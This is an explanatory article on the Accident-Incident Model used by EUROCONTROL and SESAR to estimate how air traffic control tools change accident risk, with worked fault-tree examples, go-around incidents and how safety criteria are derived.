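# The Accident-Incident Model and automated decision support in air traffic control

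## Air traffic control, safety barriers and fault trees

The Accident-Incident Model (AIM) is a set of diagrams for estimating whether a new tool or procedure will make accidents more or less likely. Analysts use it before an air traffic service introduces the change. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe, developed the model with SESAR, the European research programme for modernising air traffic management. Accidents are too rare for analysts to judge a change by counting them, since an airport could use even a harmful tool for many years without one. The model therefore combines the probabilities of the smaller failures that come before an accident.

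In *D3.2 Integrated risk framework*, written for the European research project SafeOPS, Abate and Humm (2022) applied the model to software that predicts when a landing aircraft will break off its approach. Handling a broken-off approach is a good example of what controllers do and how their work can go wrong.

### Controllers, separation and the go-around

The approach controller puts arriving aircraft in order, steers them towards the runway and spaces them out along the final approach. A few miles from the runway, the crew changes radio frequency and the tower controller takes over. The tower controller is responsible for the runway and nearby airspace, and issues clearances (formal permissions) to land, take off or cross the runway.

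Abate and Humm divide the controller's work before and during an aborted landing into four tasks. Runway management means ensuring that only one aircraft, vehicle or person uses the runway at a time, so the controller checks it by eye and on the ground radar before each clearance. Separation monitoring means keeping aircraft in the air a safe distance apart. Wake monitoring is needed because the turbulent air behind a heavy aircraft can upset a lighter one. Trajectory management means giving the instructions that achieve all this, such as telling a departing aircraft to climb straight ahead, without sending any aircraft towards a hill or a tall building.

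Separation is the minimum distance that controllers must keep between two aircraft, either horizontally or vertically. Humm and Abate (2022), in *D3.3 Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information*, give 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) and 1,000 feet as the usual criteria in conflict alerts. Near a runway, where flight paths converge, aerodrome control has no defined separation minima, according to EUROCONTROL's *Operational Safety Study Low Level Go Around* (2019). The study uses the term "erosion of safety margins" for what controllers and pilots would call a loss of separation.

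In a go-around, or missed approach, the crew breaks off a landing, by its own decision or on the controller's instruction, and climbs away to try again. Reasons include an unstable approach, wind shear and an occupied runway. Each runway has a published missed approach procedure that specifies how far to climb and where to turn. *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 3 in every 1,000 approaches in Europe end in a go-around. The manoeuvre is normal, and in light traffic its only consequence is a second approach. Abate and Humm insist that an analyst should not count it as an incident or a step towards one, since its purpose is to prevent something worse.

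A go-around is harder to handle when a departure has just left the same runway. In busy periods the gap between two arrivals may be only about 4 nautical miles, and the tower controller uses it to send off a waiting aircraft. If the second arrival then goes around, it climbs out behind the departure and is already flying fast. The controller may also learn of the go-around late, because pilots fly the aircraft first and radio afterwards. Abate and Humm put this delay at up to several tens of seconds. In good visibility the controller may see the aircraft climb before the call comes, and the radar shows the change in speed and descent rate, though not always at once.

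The controller then checks the distance, speed, route and wake category of nearby aircraft, decides whether the published procedure is still safe, and may give the crew a different heading or hold the departure below a certain height. At the same time, other controllers must be told, the flight's electronic record must be updated, and the aircraft must be fitted back into the arrival queue.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed a case of this kind at Sydney in *Close proximity involving Boeing 737, VH-VZO and Airbus A330, VH-EBJ* (2023). On the evening of 5 August 2019, a trainee was working the tower position under an instructor's supervision. A slow turboprop landed, and the trainee told an Airbus A330 to line up behind it while a Boeing 737 was 3.3 nautical miles, or roughly 80 seconds, from the runway. The instructor thought the gap "ambitious". Once the turboprop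 had left the runway, the trainee cleared the A330 for an immediate take-off, then judged that it would not leave the runway in time and told the 737 to go around.

Both published procedures required a right turn towards the east, at 600 feet onto a heading of 070 degrees for the missed approach and at 500 feet to join a track of 075 degrees for the departure. The 737 climbed through its turning height and turned only when the trainee told it to, by which time the A330 was also turning. The aircraft came within 0.42 nautical miles (about 800 metres) and 508 feet of each other. The controllers could have steered them apart by day, but had no approved way to do so at night that close to the ground. The ATSB classed the event as a loss of separation but judged the risk of collision low because the controllers had both aircraft in sight throughout.

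The ATSB stressed the accumulation of problems. The approach controller had handed over the 737 at 4.5 nautical miles behind the turboprop, although the rule was 5 unless the two controllers had agreed otherwise. The 737 flew part of the approach faster than the chart allowed, and its crew did not mention it. The trainee expected the A330 to be further away than it was. None of these would have been more than a minor concern by itself. *Immediate departure, low-level missed approach, near collision* (2020), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes an incident that began similarly, when a controller cleared a regional jet for an immediate take-off with a Boeing 717 about 3 nautical miles out.

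It is hard to say how often such conflicts become dangerous. EUROCONTROL examined 187 serious incidents around European airports from 2014 to 2016 and found that 8 (4.3%) involved a go-around begun below 400 feet. In six of the 187 incidents, only luck prevented a collision. Two of those six were conflicts after a low go-around, both at night or in bad visibility. Two events are too few to estimate a rate, and EUROCONTROL did not try to, but it considered them reason enough for a closer study.

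### Decision support, alerts and predictions

A decision support tool is software that informs or advises the controller, who still decides and acts. Most control room automation is of this kind, which Humm and Abate say is why regulators do not require formal certification of ground systems as they do for equipment on board aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies aviation AI that supports a human decision as Level 1B. At Level 2, the software makes decisions, which a person oversees and can override. Beller and colleagues suggest Level 1B for the SafeOPS predictor.

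Controllers already have tools that predict where aircraft will be. The best known, Short Term Conflict Alert, uses each aircraft's position, height and speed from surveillance data to project its path up to two minutes ahead. It flashes a red label on the radar screen if two aircraft will come closer than the separation criteria allow. Other tools use flight plans and clearances to predict 20 minutes ahead or more. All of these tools are deterministic. They apply a fixed rule to the current state of the traffic to predict its future state, assuming that no aircraft changes course.

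A deterministic alert can still be wrong. Some versions extend each aircraft's path in a straight line without accounting for the controller's instructions, so they give a false alarm when an aircraft is about to level off safely beneath another. But the controller can see why, because the cause is an assumption in a simple rule.

A go-around predictor works differently because its output is probabilistic. The SafeOPS software compares the weather and an approaching aircraft's type, speed, descent rate and other data with records of earlier approaches to the same airport to calculate how likely a go-around is. Although the software may well return the same figure every time for the same data, two approaches that look the same in the data can end differently, because the data leave out much of what determines the outcome, including what the pilots are thinking. The software will therefore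 sometimes predict a go-around that does not happen (a false positive) and sometimes miss one that does (a false negative). Beller and colleagues ask anyone who assesses such a tool to consider both kinds of error and weigh them by how often each occurs.

A conflict alert calls for action, and it has worked if the controller acts and the conflict never happens. A predicted go-around is usually not something to prevent, so the controller must instead decide how far to rely on the prediction. Humm and Abate doubt that someone under time pressure can make much of the difference between 80% and 85% on a radar screen. Beller and colleagues warn that the absence of a go-around prediction is not a prediction of a landing, and that controllers should never base a take-off clearance on it. Some of the controllers they consulted would have been content with a fast and reliable signal that a go-around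 had already begun.

### From barriers to a fault tree

To judge whether such a tool helps, an analyst needs to trace its effects through to an accident. The model does this with barriers and precursors. A barrier is a function that stops a hazardous situation from getting worse, such as runway management by the controller. A precursor is a hazardous situation that arises when a barrier fails and can lead to an accident. If the next barrier works, the sequence stops there.

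EUROCONTROL used a related chart, separate from AIM, to sort its 187 incidents. The chart for mid-air collisions, shown below, runs from ordinary traffic at the top to the last chance to avoid a collision at the bottom.

| Barrier | Situation if it fails |
|---|---|
| Planning that keeps conflicts from arising | Two aircraft are on conflicting paths |
| The controller keeps them separated | They are closer than the separation minimum |
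| The controller gives an urgent avoiding instruction | A collision is possible, and the controller has not resolved it |
| The pilots follow their onboard collision warning system | A collision is possible, and the system has not resolved it |
| The pilots see the other aircraft and turn away | Only luck is left |

Such a chart shows how far an incident went, but not why a barrier failed. Engineers use a fault tree to find out why. They write down an unwanted event, ask what would have to fail for it to happen, write those failures underneath, and do the same for each failure. In AIM the accident is at the top of the tree and normal operation at the bottom, with the barriers and precursors in between.

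The failures inside a barrier are its contributing factors. Runway management, for example, may fail because an equipment fault leaves the surveillance data wrong or missing, or because the controller makes poor use of good data. The analyst can break a contributing factor down further. The tree ends at base events, which are the factors the analyst does not break down.

Gates connect the levels. At an AND gate, the higher event happens only if all the events beneath it happen, while at an OR gate any one of them is enough. Abate and Humm illustrate the AND gate with a wrong clearance, such as one to land on a closed runway. The aircraft or vehicle ends up in the wrong place only if the controller issues the clearance and the pilot or driver carries it out without noticing the mistake.

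For a higher event A with two independent inputs, B and C, the AND gate multiplies the probabilities of failure:

P(A) = P(B) × P(C)

The OR gate is easier to work out from the other side. A fails to happen only if neither B nor C happens, so one multiplies the two probabilities of success and subtracts the result from 1:

P(A) = 1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))

Each additional input adds one more factor to the product. When all the probabilities are small, the OR formula gives almost the same result as adding them.

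Suppose a controller issues a wrong clearance once in 1,000 times (0.001) and the crew misses such a mistake once in 10 (0.1). The AND gate multiplies these probabilities (0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001), so a crew carries out a wrong clearance once in every 10,000 clearances. This is a tenth of what the rate would be if crews caught no mistakes.

The figure of 0.001 has causes of its own, and these go under an OR gate, since any one of them can produce the wrong clearance. Abate and Humm list three groups, to which the probabilities here are again an invented addition:

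- The controller has wrong or missing information: 0.0004
- The controller has good information but misjudges the situation: 0.0005
- Controllers and crews communicate or coordinate badly: 0.0001

The chance that none of the three occurs is 0.9996 × 0.9995 × 0.9999, or about 0.9990003. Subtracting this from 1 gives 0.0009997. This is close enough to the 0.001 above it that the top of the tree stays at 0.0001.

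If a new tool gave the controller more time to think and so halved the chance of misjudgement, from 0.0005 to 0.00025, the probability of a wrong clearance would drop to about 0.00075 and that of the top event to 0.000075, a quarter less than before. A tool that halved the crew's chance of missing the mistake would halve the probability of the top event. The same proportional improvement therefore reduces the risk twice as much in the second case, which is hard to see without the tree. A tool can also do harm, and the effect again depends on where in the tree it acts. If it sometimes gave the controller misleading information, the first of the three probabilities would rise, and so would the probability of the top event.

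Both formulas assume that the inputs are independent, meaning that one failure does not change the probability of the others. Abate and Humm make this assumption for all distinct contributing factors at the same level of the tree.

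## From the Integrated Risk Picture to the Accident-Incident Model

AIM grew out of an earlier EUROCONTROL model, the Integrated Risk Picture (IRP), which made some allowance for failures that are not independent. The IRP estimates how much air traffic management contributes to the risk of aircraft accidents in Europe, and which failures account for that contribution. EUROCONTROL's Experimental Centre published the main report on the IRP in April 2006, covering 2005 and a forecast for 2012.

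The builders put everything into a single model because the parts of an air traffic system depend on one another. Humm and Abate (2021), in *D3.1 Risk framework*, give this interdependence as the general reason for using risk models. An analyst can assess each part separately, but a model can represent the connections between them.

### What the risk picture measured

Cozon and Spouge (2007), in *OATA Preliminary System Safety Assessment (En-Route)*, show in detail how the IRP works. They wrote for the risk consultancy Det Norske Veritas, which EUROCONTROL had hired to assess a planned common design for Europe's air traffic systems. For the assessment, they extended the IRP's fault trees for mid-air collisions en route, the part of a flight between departure and approach. They compared 2005 with 2020, when they expected 2.2 times as much commercial traffic. Their 2020 figures describe how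 well each part of the system would have to work for Europe to meet its safety target, and are not a forecast.

En-route controllers work in pairs. The planning controller looks ahead at the flights due to enter their block of airspace and tries to remove conflicts before they arise. The executive controller talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft apart. Cozon and Spouge call a conflict plannable if it follows from the routes the aircraft were meant to fly, and unplannable if a pilot departs from an instruction, or if a military aircraft or one flying by visual rules strays into controlled airspace. The table gives their estimates for both, and for Short Term Conflict Alert, the warning on the controller's screen.

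| Failure | Chance in 2005 | Chance in the 2020 target case | Share of collisions it contributes to, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers do not keep the aircraft apart in a plannable conflict | 2.0% | 0.98% | 15% |
| Controllers do not keep the aircraft apart in an unplannable conflict | 23% | 11% | 52% |
| The conflict alert does not lead to a recovery once separation is lost | 67% | 34% | 100% |

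The last column shows the largest possible reduction in collisions from eliminating that failure alone. The shares add up to more than 100% because an accident happens only when several barriers fail, and fixing any one of them would have prevented it. Much of the conflict alert's poor figure for 2005 was due to the alert not being installed everywhere. Cozon and Spouge estimated that 36% of losses of separation occurred where controllers had no such alert.

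### Where the numbers came from

The modellers obtained the 2% for plannable conflicts by extrapolating results from air traffic control simulations to real traffic. To divide this figure among the causes, they used AIRPROX reports, which pilots and controllers file when two aircraft have come worryingly close. They had ten suitable reports from the United Kingdom and EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre for 2001 to 2003.

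In three of the ten reports, the controller's instruction had not reached the pilot properly, so the modellers assigned this cause three tenths of the total (0.3 × 0.020 = 0.006). The pilot had not responded badly to an instruction in any of the reports, but the modellers counted this cause as one report in ten, or 0.002, instead of entering zero. They assigned the remaining 0.012 to inadequate instructions from the controller.

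They then divided the 0.012 in the same way. Four of the seven reports about instructions concerned poor planning of the separation, which gave 0.0069. In two of those four, the controller had misjudged what was needed, which gave 0.0035. The estimated probability that a controller misjudges the separation of two aircraft is therefore based on two incidents.

There were often no incidents to count for software failures, so Cozon and Spouge assumed that several of these failures, including those of the systems for passing flights between sectors, caused 10% of the event above them in the tree, and that others caused 2.5%. The evidence was weakest for these parts of the model, which matter most to anyone who wants to add a new tool.

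### Failures that share a cause

Two barriers often fail for the same reason. Suppose a controller notices a conflict, plans to deal with it later and forgets, with a reminder tool as a safeguard. In the 2020 case, the controller forgets in 0.0018 of plannable conflicts, and the reminder fails in 0.29 of them. An AND gate with independent inputs would put the probability that both fail at 0.0018 × 0.29, or about 0.0005. Cozon and Spouge arrive at 0.0011, about twice as much.

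The difference comes from what they call common causes, mainly poor performance by the controller. Someone too distracted to remember the conflict is also likely to have neglected the reminder tool. The modellers assumed that the reminder would also fail in about half of all cases of forgetting. If the two failures were independent, the tool would prevent some 70% of the lapses, but under this assumption it would prevent little more than a third. The proportion was largely a guess, and Cozon and Spouge describe common causes as a particularly uncertain part of the IRP.

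Software can also link two barriers. *Identification of critical scenarios of risk* (Mehadhebi, 2015) gives an example from a SESAR safety study. Mehadhebi managed the safety case for a new control system at France's air navigation service provider, and he was looking for single faults that would get past both controllers. One was an error in the height at which a flight is due to enter a sector. The planning controller uses this height to check for conflicts, and the executive controller's screen uses it to select which flights to display. If the height is wrong, the planning controller can miss a conflict and the executive controller may not see the aircraft at all. An existing industry standard had classed the underlying prediction error as less serious than this outcome warranted.

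### Influences outside the trees

An analyst can draw a radar failure in a fault tree as an event that leads to missing data. Poor teamwork and badly designed displays do not fit into a fault tree, because they make many kinds of error more likely without directly causing any one of them. The IRP therefore has separate influence models, which adjust the probabilities of the base events.

Each influence gets a score, and 70 represents the European average in 2005. For the controller, the scored influences are staffing and other resources, competence, the display and controls, personal reliability, procedures and teamwork. The model also scores the equipment, the information that reaches the controller and the design of the airspace. It turns a score above 70 into a factor below 1 and multiplies the base event's probability by it. For the task of keeping aircraft apart, the 2020 factors were:

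- The controller: 0.88
- The air traffic control system: 0.86
- Information from flight plans, radar, pilots and other controllers: 0.66
- Airspace design: 1.00, or no change

Their product is 0.50, so the probability of misjudging a separation drops by half, from 0.0035 to 0.0017.

The controller's factor would have been 0.85 without a correction for a side effect of better equipment. A conflict detection tool, for example, might weaken the planning controller's own skill at finding conflicts. Experts at EUROCONTROL judged that such effects could cancel up to a fifth of the benefit, so equipment that should reduce errors by 10% might reduce them by only 8%. Cozon and Spouge made this limit a requirement for the new systems, but they doubted that anyone could show that a real system met it and wondered whether it was only a modelling assumption. Still, the IRP accounted for this kind of harm,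 which occurs when the tool works as designed.

### SESAR takes over the model

The IRP existed before SESAR began. Mehadhebi explains that SESAR adopted it as its map of existing risk and renamed it the Accident-Incident Model. The new name was in use by April 2014, when Andrew Kilner completed a report for SESAR on the model's validation. Safety studies had concentrated on what happens when a new system fails, but SESAR's analysts also looked at its benefits, and began by using the map to find existing risks that the system should reduce when it works properly.

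Mehadhebi reproduces the en-route tree from the 2014 report. The tree shows the frequency of each event, the effectiveness of each barrier and the relative frequency of the events that lead to the same precursor. The rate of fatal mid-air collisions, at the top of the tree, is 4 per billion flight hours, or 6 per billion flights if a flight lasts an hour and a half.

The 2014 tree kept much of the older structure, including the sorting of conflicts by origin, but made finer distinctions. Cozon and Spouge divided conflicts into plannable ones, unplannable ones and those that a controller creates. They suggested that later work might treat aircraft flying by visual rules separately, because controllers have no legal duty to keep other traffic apart from unidentified aircraft of this kind. The 2014 tree has one branch for conflicts from unmanaged airspace and another for conflicts that arise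 when crews use onboard equipment to keep their own distance from other aircraft. It also splits the balancing of traffic against capacity, a single event in the earlier version, into a short-term barrier and a longer-term one.

Work on models of this type continued at EUROCONTROL. *Integrated Risk Modelling in ATM* (Kilner and Llobet Lopez, 2019) presented IRiS, a risk model for Europe that covers mid-air collisions en route and in the busy airspace around airports, as well as collisions on runways and taxiways. IRiS uses the same arrangement of precursors, barriers, contributors and gates, and places luck, called "providence", after the last warning system.

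### Templates and codes

SESAR's analysts divide AIM into templates, one for each type of accident and often one for each phase of flight, because the barriers differ. For example, controllers have different means of preventing a mid-air collision on final approach and just after take-off, so AIM has a separate mid-air collision template for each. Other templates cover dangerous encounters with wake turbulence, runway excursions (an aircraft running off the runway) and controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground.

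The templates do not cover some situations. Abate and Humm point out that the runway excursion template covers only landings. No template covers a controller cancelling a take-off while the aircraft is rolling, although the crew might then be unable to stop in time. Abate and Humm suggest that this event may be too rare to supply the data for a template.

Each template lists the precursors in order of increasing severity. On final approach, for example, the first is a loss of minimum separation during a missed approach. If the later barriers also fail, this becomes a mid-air conflict, then an imminent collision, then a near collision and finally the accident.

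Below the barriers, every contributing factor has a code. The letters identify the barrier, and each number after them takes the reader one level further down. The IRP already used a similar system, and one of its longer codes shows how it works:

- MB9: the planning controller's plan leaves a conflict in place
- MB9.4: the planning for conflicts some way ahead was inadequate
- MB9.4.1: nobody identified the conflict
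- MB9.4.1.2: the conflict detection tool was no help
- MB9.4.1.2.3: the tool gave an alert and the planning controller did not respond

The last of these is a base event. An analyst can therefore tell from the code which barrier a failure belongs to and how it leads to that barrier. Two teams assessing different tools can also check whether both claim credit for reducing the same failure.

### The Runway Collision template

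A collision between two aircraft, or between an aircraft and a vehicle, is at the top of this template. It can develop from a runway incursion, in which someone or something is on the runway when it should not be. An incursion usually ends without harm because a pilot, driver or controller reacts in time. The runway management barrier is meant to prevent incursions, and AIM breaks this barrier down as far as a fifth level.

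Abate and Humm reproduce the part of the barrier that deals with wrong clearances. This part divides into the three groups of causes already listed: inadequate information, wrong assessment and poor coordination.

Inadequate information (RBY.1.2) includes faulty surveillance data, a wrong or unavailable flight plan or runway status, and a pilot or driver reporting the wrong position. Some of these are equipment failures and others are human errors, but in each case the controller starts with a false picture of the situation.

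Wrong assessment (RBY.1.3) is a single event in the original template. An analyst can enter its probability but cannot record whether the controller was tired, rushed or misled by their expectations.

Poor coordination can leave someone on the runway by mistake even when the controller's own assessment was right.

If the status display is out of date, for example, a controller may clear an aircraft to land on a closed runway. The fault begins in RBY.1.2 and leads to a wrong clearance. If the pilots notice the closure and go around, there is no incursion, and the controller's error shows up only as an extra approach.

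The Runway Collision template that Abate and Humm had in 2022 gave no estimated failure rates for individual events, so no one could use it to calculate how often a runway collision happens. More mature templates, such as the one for mid-air collisions on final approach, included these rates. The Runway Collision template lacked them because it was still being developed and, Abate and Humm suppose, there may not have been enough data to validate it. An analyst could use it to trace how a tool might affect a runway incursion, but would have to find the probabilities elsewhere.

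### Estimating accidents that hardly ever happen

Data is also scarce for air traffic risks beyond runways. In *Air Traffic Management Safety Challenges*, published the same year as Cozon and Spouge's report, the Cranfield researcher Peter Brooker (2007) observed that safety targets had become extremely demanding because they required improvement on a record that was already good. Analysts had to use "statistically incomplete evidence" to judge whether a system met them, and he asked how anyone could assure safety without precise estimates of future risks. The collision rate in the 2014 tree illustrates the difficulty, since four per billion flight hours is one collision every 250 million hours.

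The modellers therefore also use incidents, which are much more common than accidents and show which barriers failed and which held. Cozon and Spouge argue that a model built on accidents and incidents gives more realistic predictions than expert judgement. Mehadhebi describes a case at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport that supports their doubts about expert judgement, though the better answer there came from a simulation. A conventional hazard study, the kind that relies on brainstorming with controllers, had judged a runway hazard acceptable. The simulation showed that the alert for runway incursions tended to come after the pilots had seen the intruder and acted. Controllers could easily believe that they had resolved the conflict themselves. In poor visibility the pilots would not see the intruder so early, and the analysts concluded that the hazard was not acceptable.

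Cozon and Spouge concede that each probability in their model is "extremely uncertain". They consider the model as a whole much more robust, because the modellers started from the known number of accidents and incidents and worked down to the causes. If better data raised the estimate for one cause, the estimates for the others would have to fall to keep the total the same.

This is a good defence of the total, but the effect of a new tool depends on how the total is divided. In the example of plannable conflicts, inadequate instructions accounted for 0.012 out of 0.020 and faulty communication for 0.006. If the true figures were 0.008 and 0.010, the total would be the same, but a tool that halved the number of inadequate instructions would reduce it by only 20%, instead of the 30% the model predicted. An error of that size is quite possible with so few reports. Even if the ten reports were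 a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Incidents also come from the current system, so studying them cannot reveal the failures that a new one will bring. Mehadhebi saw this in the results of a large trial in Toulouse in March and April 2009, in which French controllers replaced their paper flight strips with an electronic system. After two days of training, they forgot to enter up to 10% of the turns they had given to pilots by radio. Wrong entries were rarer, at under 1%, but one type was dangerous, and it was new because controllers using paper strips had no such entry to make. If a controller cleared an aircraft to climb to 32,000 feet but entered 28,000, the system would give no warning of another aircraft at 30,000 until the first had climbed past 28,000.

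In one exercise, controllers lost separation several times, for reasons that were unclear at first. The cause was a badly tuned decision support tool for sequencing arrivals, which kept putting slow aircraft ahead of fast ones. The executive controller spent so much effort rearranging them that they missed some conflicts. The planning controller, without paper strips to show which tasks were outstanding, did not step in.

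For the new French system, Mehadhebi's team kept the fault tree but left out the probabilities. In their place, the team described the situations in which controllers make mistakes and noted whether a new tool should make each mistake less likely, might make it more likely, or might do so only if controllers used the tool incorrectly.

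## How the model is used to assess a change

Unlike Mehadhebi's team, SESAR's analysts keep the probabilities, because they have to state how much a change must reduce risk. Their handbook is the SESAR Safety Reference Material, and the work starts early. Analysts write the first safety requirements before engineers begin on the technical solution. The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe the change, including what controllers and crews will do differently.
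2. Find the barriers and base events in AIM that the change affects.
3. State safety criteria, which say how the frequency of a precursor must change.
4. Derive requirements for the equipment, the procedures and the people.

The description usually consists of short accounts of single tasks. In one that Mehadhebi quotes, a controller revises the height at which a flight will enter the next sector, the controller there receives the new height electronically, and the flight's label on the screen changes. Even this small task affects two barriers, because both the planning and the executive controller of the next sector use the height.

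### Safety criteria

A safety criterion usually compares the frequency of a precursor after the change with its frequency now. The 2014 en-route tree gives these frequencies for the steps towards a mid-air collision:

| Situation | Occurrences per million flight hours |
|---|---|
| A planned conflict reaches the executive controller | 33,000 |
| Two aircraft are about to lose separation | 69 |
| A collision is imminent | 34 |
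| Every warning has failed and only luck is left | 4.5 |
| The aircraft collide | 0.0049 |

No trial could show a change in the last row, but planned conflicts occur about once in 30 flight hours, so even a short simulation contains many of them. Analysts therefore write their criteria for precursors and rely on the tree to link those precursors to accidents.

Suppose an air traffic service expects 25% more flight hours and does not want more collisions. The rate per flight hour must then fall by 20%. If the change leaves the later barriers as effective as before, it is enough to reduce imminent losses of separation by 20%, from 69 to 55 per million flight hours. (Denser traffic also creates more conflicts per flight hour, so a real criterion would have to be stricter.)

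The tree also shows where such a reduction could come from. Planned conflicts lead to 52.5% of the imminent losses of separation, and crews or aircraft that deviate from their instructions lead to 20%. Conflicts that controllers create lead to another 14%, and the other 13.5% come from unmanaged airspace. A tool that halved controllers' failures in planned conflicts would prevent 18 of the 69 and meet the criterion. One that halved the conflicts controllers create would prevent only 5.

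### The success approach and the failure approach

The 18 prevented cases are the benefit of a tool that works as intended. In the success approach, analysts work out what the system must do to achieve such a benefit. In the failure approach, they work out how much risk its faults may add. The two parts have to fit under one limit:

risk when everything works + risk added by failures ≤ tolerable risk

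The first term is never zero. When European states halved the vertical separation between high-flying aircraft from 2,000 to 1,000 feet, they accepted a limit of 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from loss of vertical separation. At most 2.5 of these could come from aircraft not holding their height accurately. Every altimeter has some error, so part of this risk would remain even if nothing broke and nobody made a mistake. The rest of the limit was for mistakes by controllers and crews.

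In the invented example, the tool leaves 51 imminent losses of separation per million flight hours, and the criterion allows 55. The tool's failures can therefore add up to about 4 per million flight hours without exceeding the criterion.

Assessing a decision support tool requires both calculations. Analysts who looked only at failures would count the 4 added cases and none of the 18 prevented ones, so any new tool would appear to make matters worse. Crediting the tool with all 18 would ignore the times when it is wrong or unavailable. An outage may be harmful even though the controller can go back to working without the tool, because a controller who has relied on it for a year may be out of practice.

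Loss of practice can also reduce the benefit while the tool is working. If it cancelled a fifth of the improvement, which is the most the Integrated Risk Picture allowed for, the 18 prevented cases would fall to about 14.4 and the allowance for failures would shrink from 4.3 to 0.7. A modest error in the estimated benefit can therefore use up most of that allowance.

### Severity classes and tolerable frequencies

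To turn that allowance into requirements, analysts list the hazards, such as a tool showing the wrong height or giving no warning of a conflict, and assign each one a severity class based on how close it could bring an aircraft to an accident. Class 1 is the accident itself, and higher-numbered classes are less severe. In the mid-air collision template, the class depends largely on which barriers are left.

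EUROCONTROL's older guidance on functional hazard assessment, *FHA*, sets out the principle that each severity class has a maximum frequency for harmful effects, per flight hour, per hour of operation or per sector. The companion guidance, *Safety Objective Classification Scheme*, uses this maximum to limit the frequency of the hazard itself, based on its worst credible effect. A hazard that nearly always ends harmlessly can therefore still have a strict limit.

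If analysts can estimate how often the hazard leads to the outcome, they can calculate the limit more closely:

maximum frequency of a hazard = tolerable frequency of the outcome ÷ (number of hazards × chance that the hazard leads to the outcome)

The formula includes the number of hazards because they all share the same allowance. Suppose the tool in the example has ten hazards, each of which leads to an imminent loss of separation one time in five. The limit for each hazard is then 4.3 ÷ (10 × 0.2), or about 2.2 occurrences per million flight hours. In a sector that always has ten aircraft in it, this is one occurrence of each hazard in just over five years.

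The result depends on how the analysts count hazards. If they split one hazard into two, every limit becomes stricter, even though the tool is the same. The chance that a hazard leads to the outcome is often only an expert's estimate, and doubling that estimate halves the hazard's limit.

### A tool for spacing arrivals

Some tools increase airport capacity and need only keep risk at its existing level. One example is SESAR's optimised runway delivery tool, which helps controllers space aircraft on final approach, where wake turbulence is the main constraint. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Separation delivery tool increases capacity in the arrival stream* reports that a European scheme with more wake categories than the international one already allows up to 8% more arrivals at airports such as Paris Charles de Gaulle. The tool can apply this scheme and two finer ones, one that sets a minimum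 separation for each pair of aircraft types and one that reduces the minimum in suitable weather.

The relevant template covers wake encounters on final approach, and the affected barrier is the controllers' management of spacing. The success approach begins here with a possible loss of safety, because an aircraft following more closely may meet stronger wake even when the tool and the controller both perform correctly. Analysts therefore have to compare the chance and strength of an encounter for the same two aircraft under the old and new minimums.

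They also have to consider that the gap shrinks during the approach, because the leading aircraft slows down first. Suppose both aircraft fly at 160 knots until they are 4 nautical miles from the runway and at 130 knots after that. A 5-mile gap shrinks to about 4.1 miles by the time the leader reaches the runway. If the wake minimum is 4 miles, a controller who sets up a gap of exactly 4 miles will end up below the minimum. The success requirement is that the tool should show the controller a distance that will still be sufficient when the leader reaches the runway.

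On the failure side, the flight plan might contain the wrong aircraft type. The tool would then show the correct distance for a different pair of aircraft, and a controller who followed it closely would have no spare distance to cover the error. An experienced controller might notice a wrong gap when there are only a few broad wake categories, but a table with a separate figure for every pair is much harder to remember. The assessment therefore has to set stricter requirements for the aircraft data and the checks on it as the rules become finer.

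SESAR developed the tool and the new minima together. A later safety assessment report by the SESAR Joint Undertaking extends the work on fixed minima for pairs of aircraft types and uses its results to inform the operational, performance and technical requirements. The tool and the minima then went into a demonstration project, which CORDIS's *Safely Optimized Runway Throughput* describes as part of a search for more runway capacity "while maintaining safety levels". This criterion requires that risk not increase, so an assessment can meet it without showing that the tool prevents any accidents.

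### An error in shared flight data

The earlier example of a wrong entry height, which can defeat two barriers, shows how a severity class leads to a requirement. The example comes from a SESAR study of a system in which control centres share one electronic record for each flight. EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment, had already assigned a severity class to each hazard in its published standard for the system. Mehadhebi and his colleagues had to check whether those classes were strict enough for the way SESAR wanted controllers to use the system.

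The analysis started from the two controllers' shared use of the height and traced the fault to its technical causes. The system uses each flight's predicted path to select the centres that should receive its record. If the prediction leaves out a sector, the centre there may not receive a revised height. The flight's label may then still show the old height, which can defeat both barriers.

The analysts assumed that Short Term Conflict Alert would still work, so they put the outcome in class 3. The standard had put path prediction errors in class 4. Since such an error could lead directly to the class 3 outcome, the prediction function needed the stricter limit.

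The analysts found the problem with class 4 by starting from the controllers' tasks. A team that examined only the prediction software would have had little reason to object to that class. But the result also depends on the conflict alert. If the same wrong data could also disable the alert, class 3 would be too lenient.

### Guessing which risks a system will reduce

Mehadhebi sees much merit in the SESAR method from an air navigation service provider's point of view. It bases its argument for safety on past incidents and aims at "an actual reduction of the accidents and incidents". He compares it with an older EUROCAE method for services that use data links, which produces requirements that manufacturers can readily use but gives less information about how controllers will use the equipment. European regulators did not accept the EUROCAE method as sufficient proof of safety. The SESAR method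 follows the controllers' work closely, but it is difficult to use it to produce documents of the same industrial maturity.

The weak point is the step from existing risks to success requirements. Analysts look at where the risk lies today and, in Mehadhebi's word, "guess" which parts of it the new system could reduce. Incidents give them evidence that the risk exists but not that the system will reduce it, so what they call an actual reduction is a forecast.

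The order in which SESAR projects develop makes the guess harder. In textbook engineering, the service provider states a need, a manufacturer designs something to meet it, and the provider checks the result. Mehadhebi observes that in SESAR at least part of the technology often exists already, and the provider adapts its needs to make the most of it. The analyst then has to find a risk that suits the product, and that risk may not be one of the largest. A tool can meet all its success requirements and still make little difference, like the hypothetical tool that prevented only 5 of 69 losses of separation.

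His remedy has two parts. The first is the map without probabilities that his team built for the new French control system. It covers only the first two barriers, planning and tactical separation. For each barrier, the team named two general ways controllers fail. The planning controller may be unaware of a conflict, or may know of it but leave it unresolved without realising. The executive controller may be unaware of a conflict, or the two controllers may turn a safe situation into a conflict without noticing.

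The team then divided each of these according to the situation. A planning controller can miss a conflict between two flights from the same neighbouring sector because the controllers in each sector think those in the other will deal with it. If the flights come from different sectors, the usual cause is a failure to detect the conflict. If one flight is already in the sector, the executive controller may have changed its path without telling the planning controller. In each situation, the team looked for mistakes caused by wrong information and mistakes in carrying out the task.

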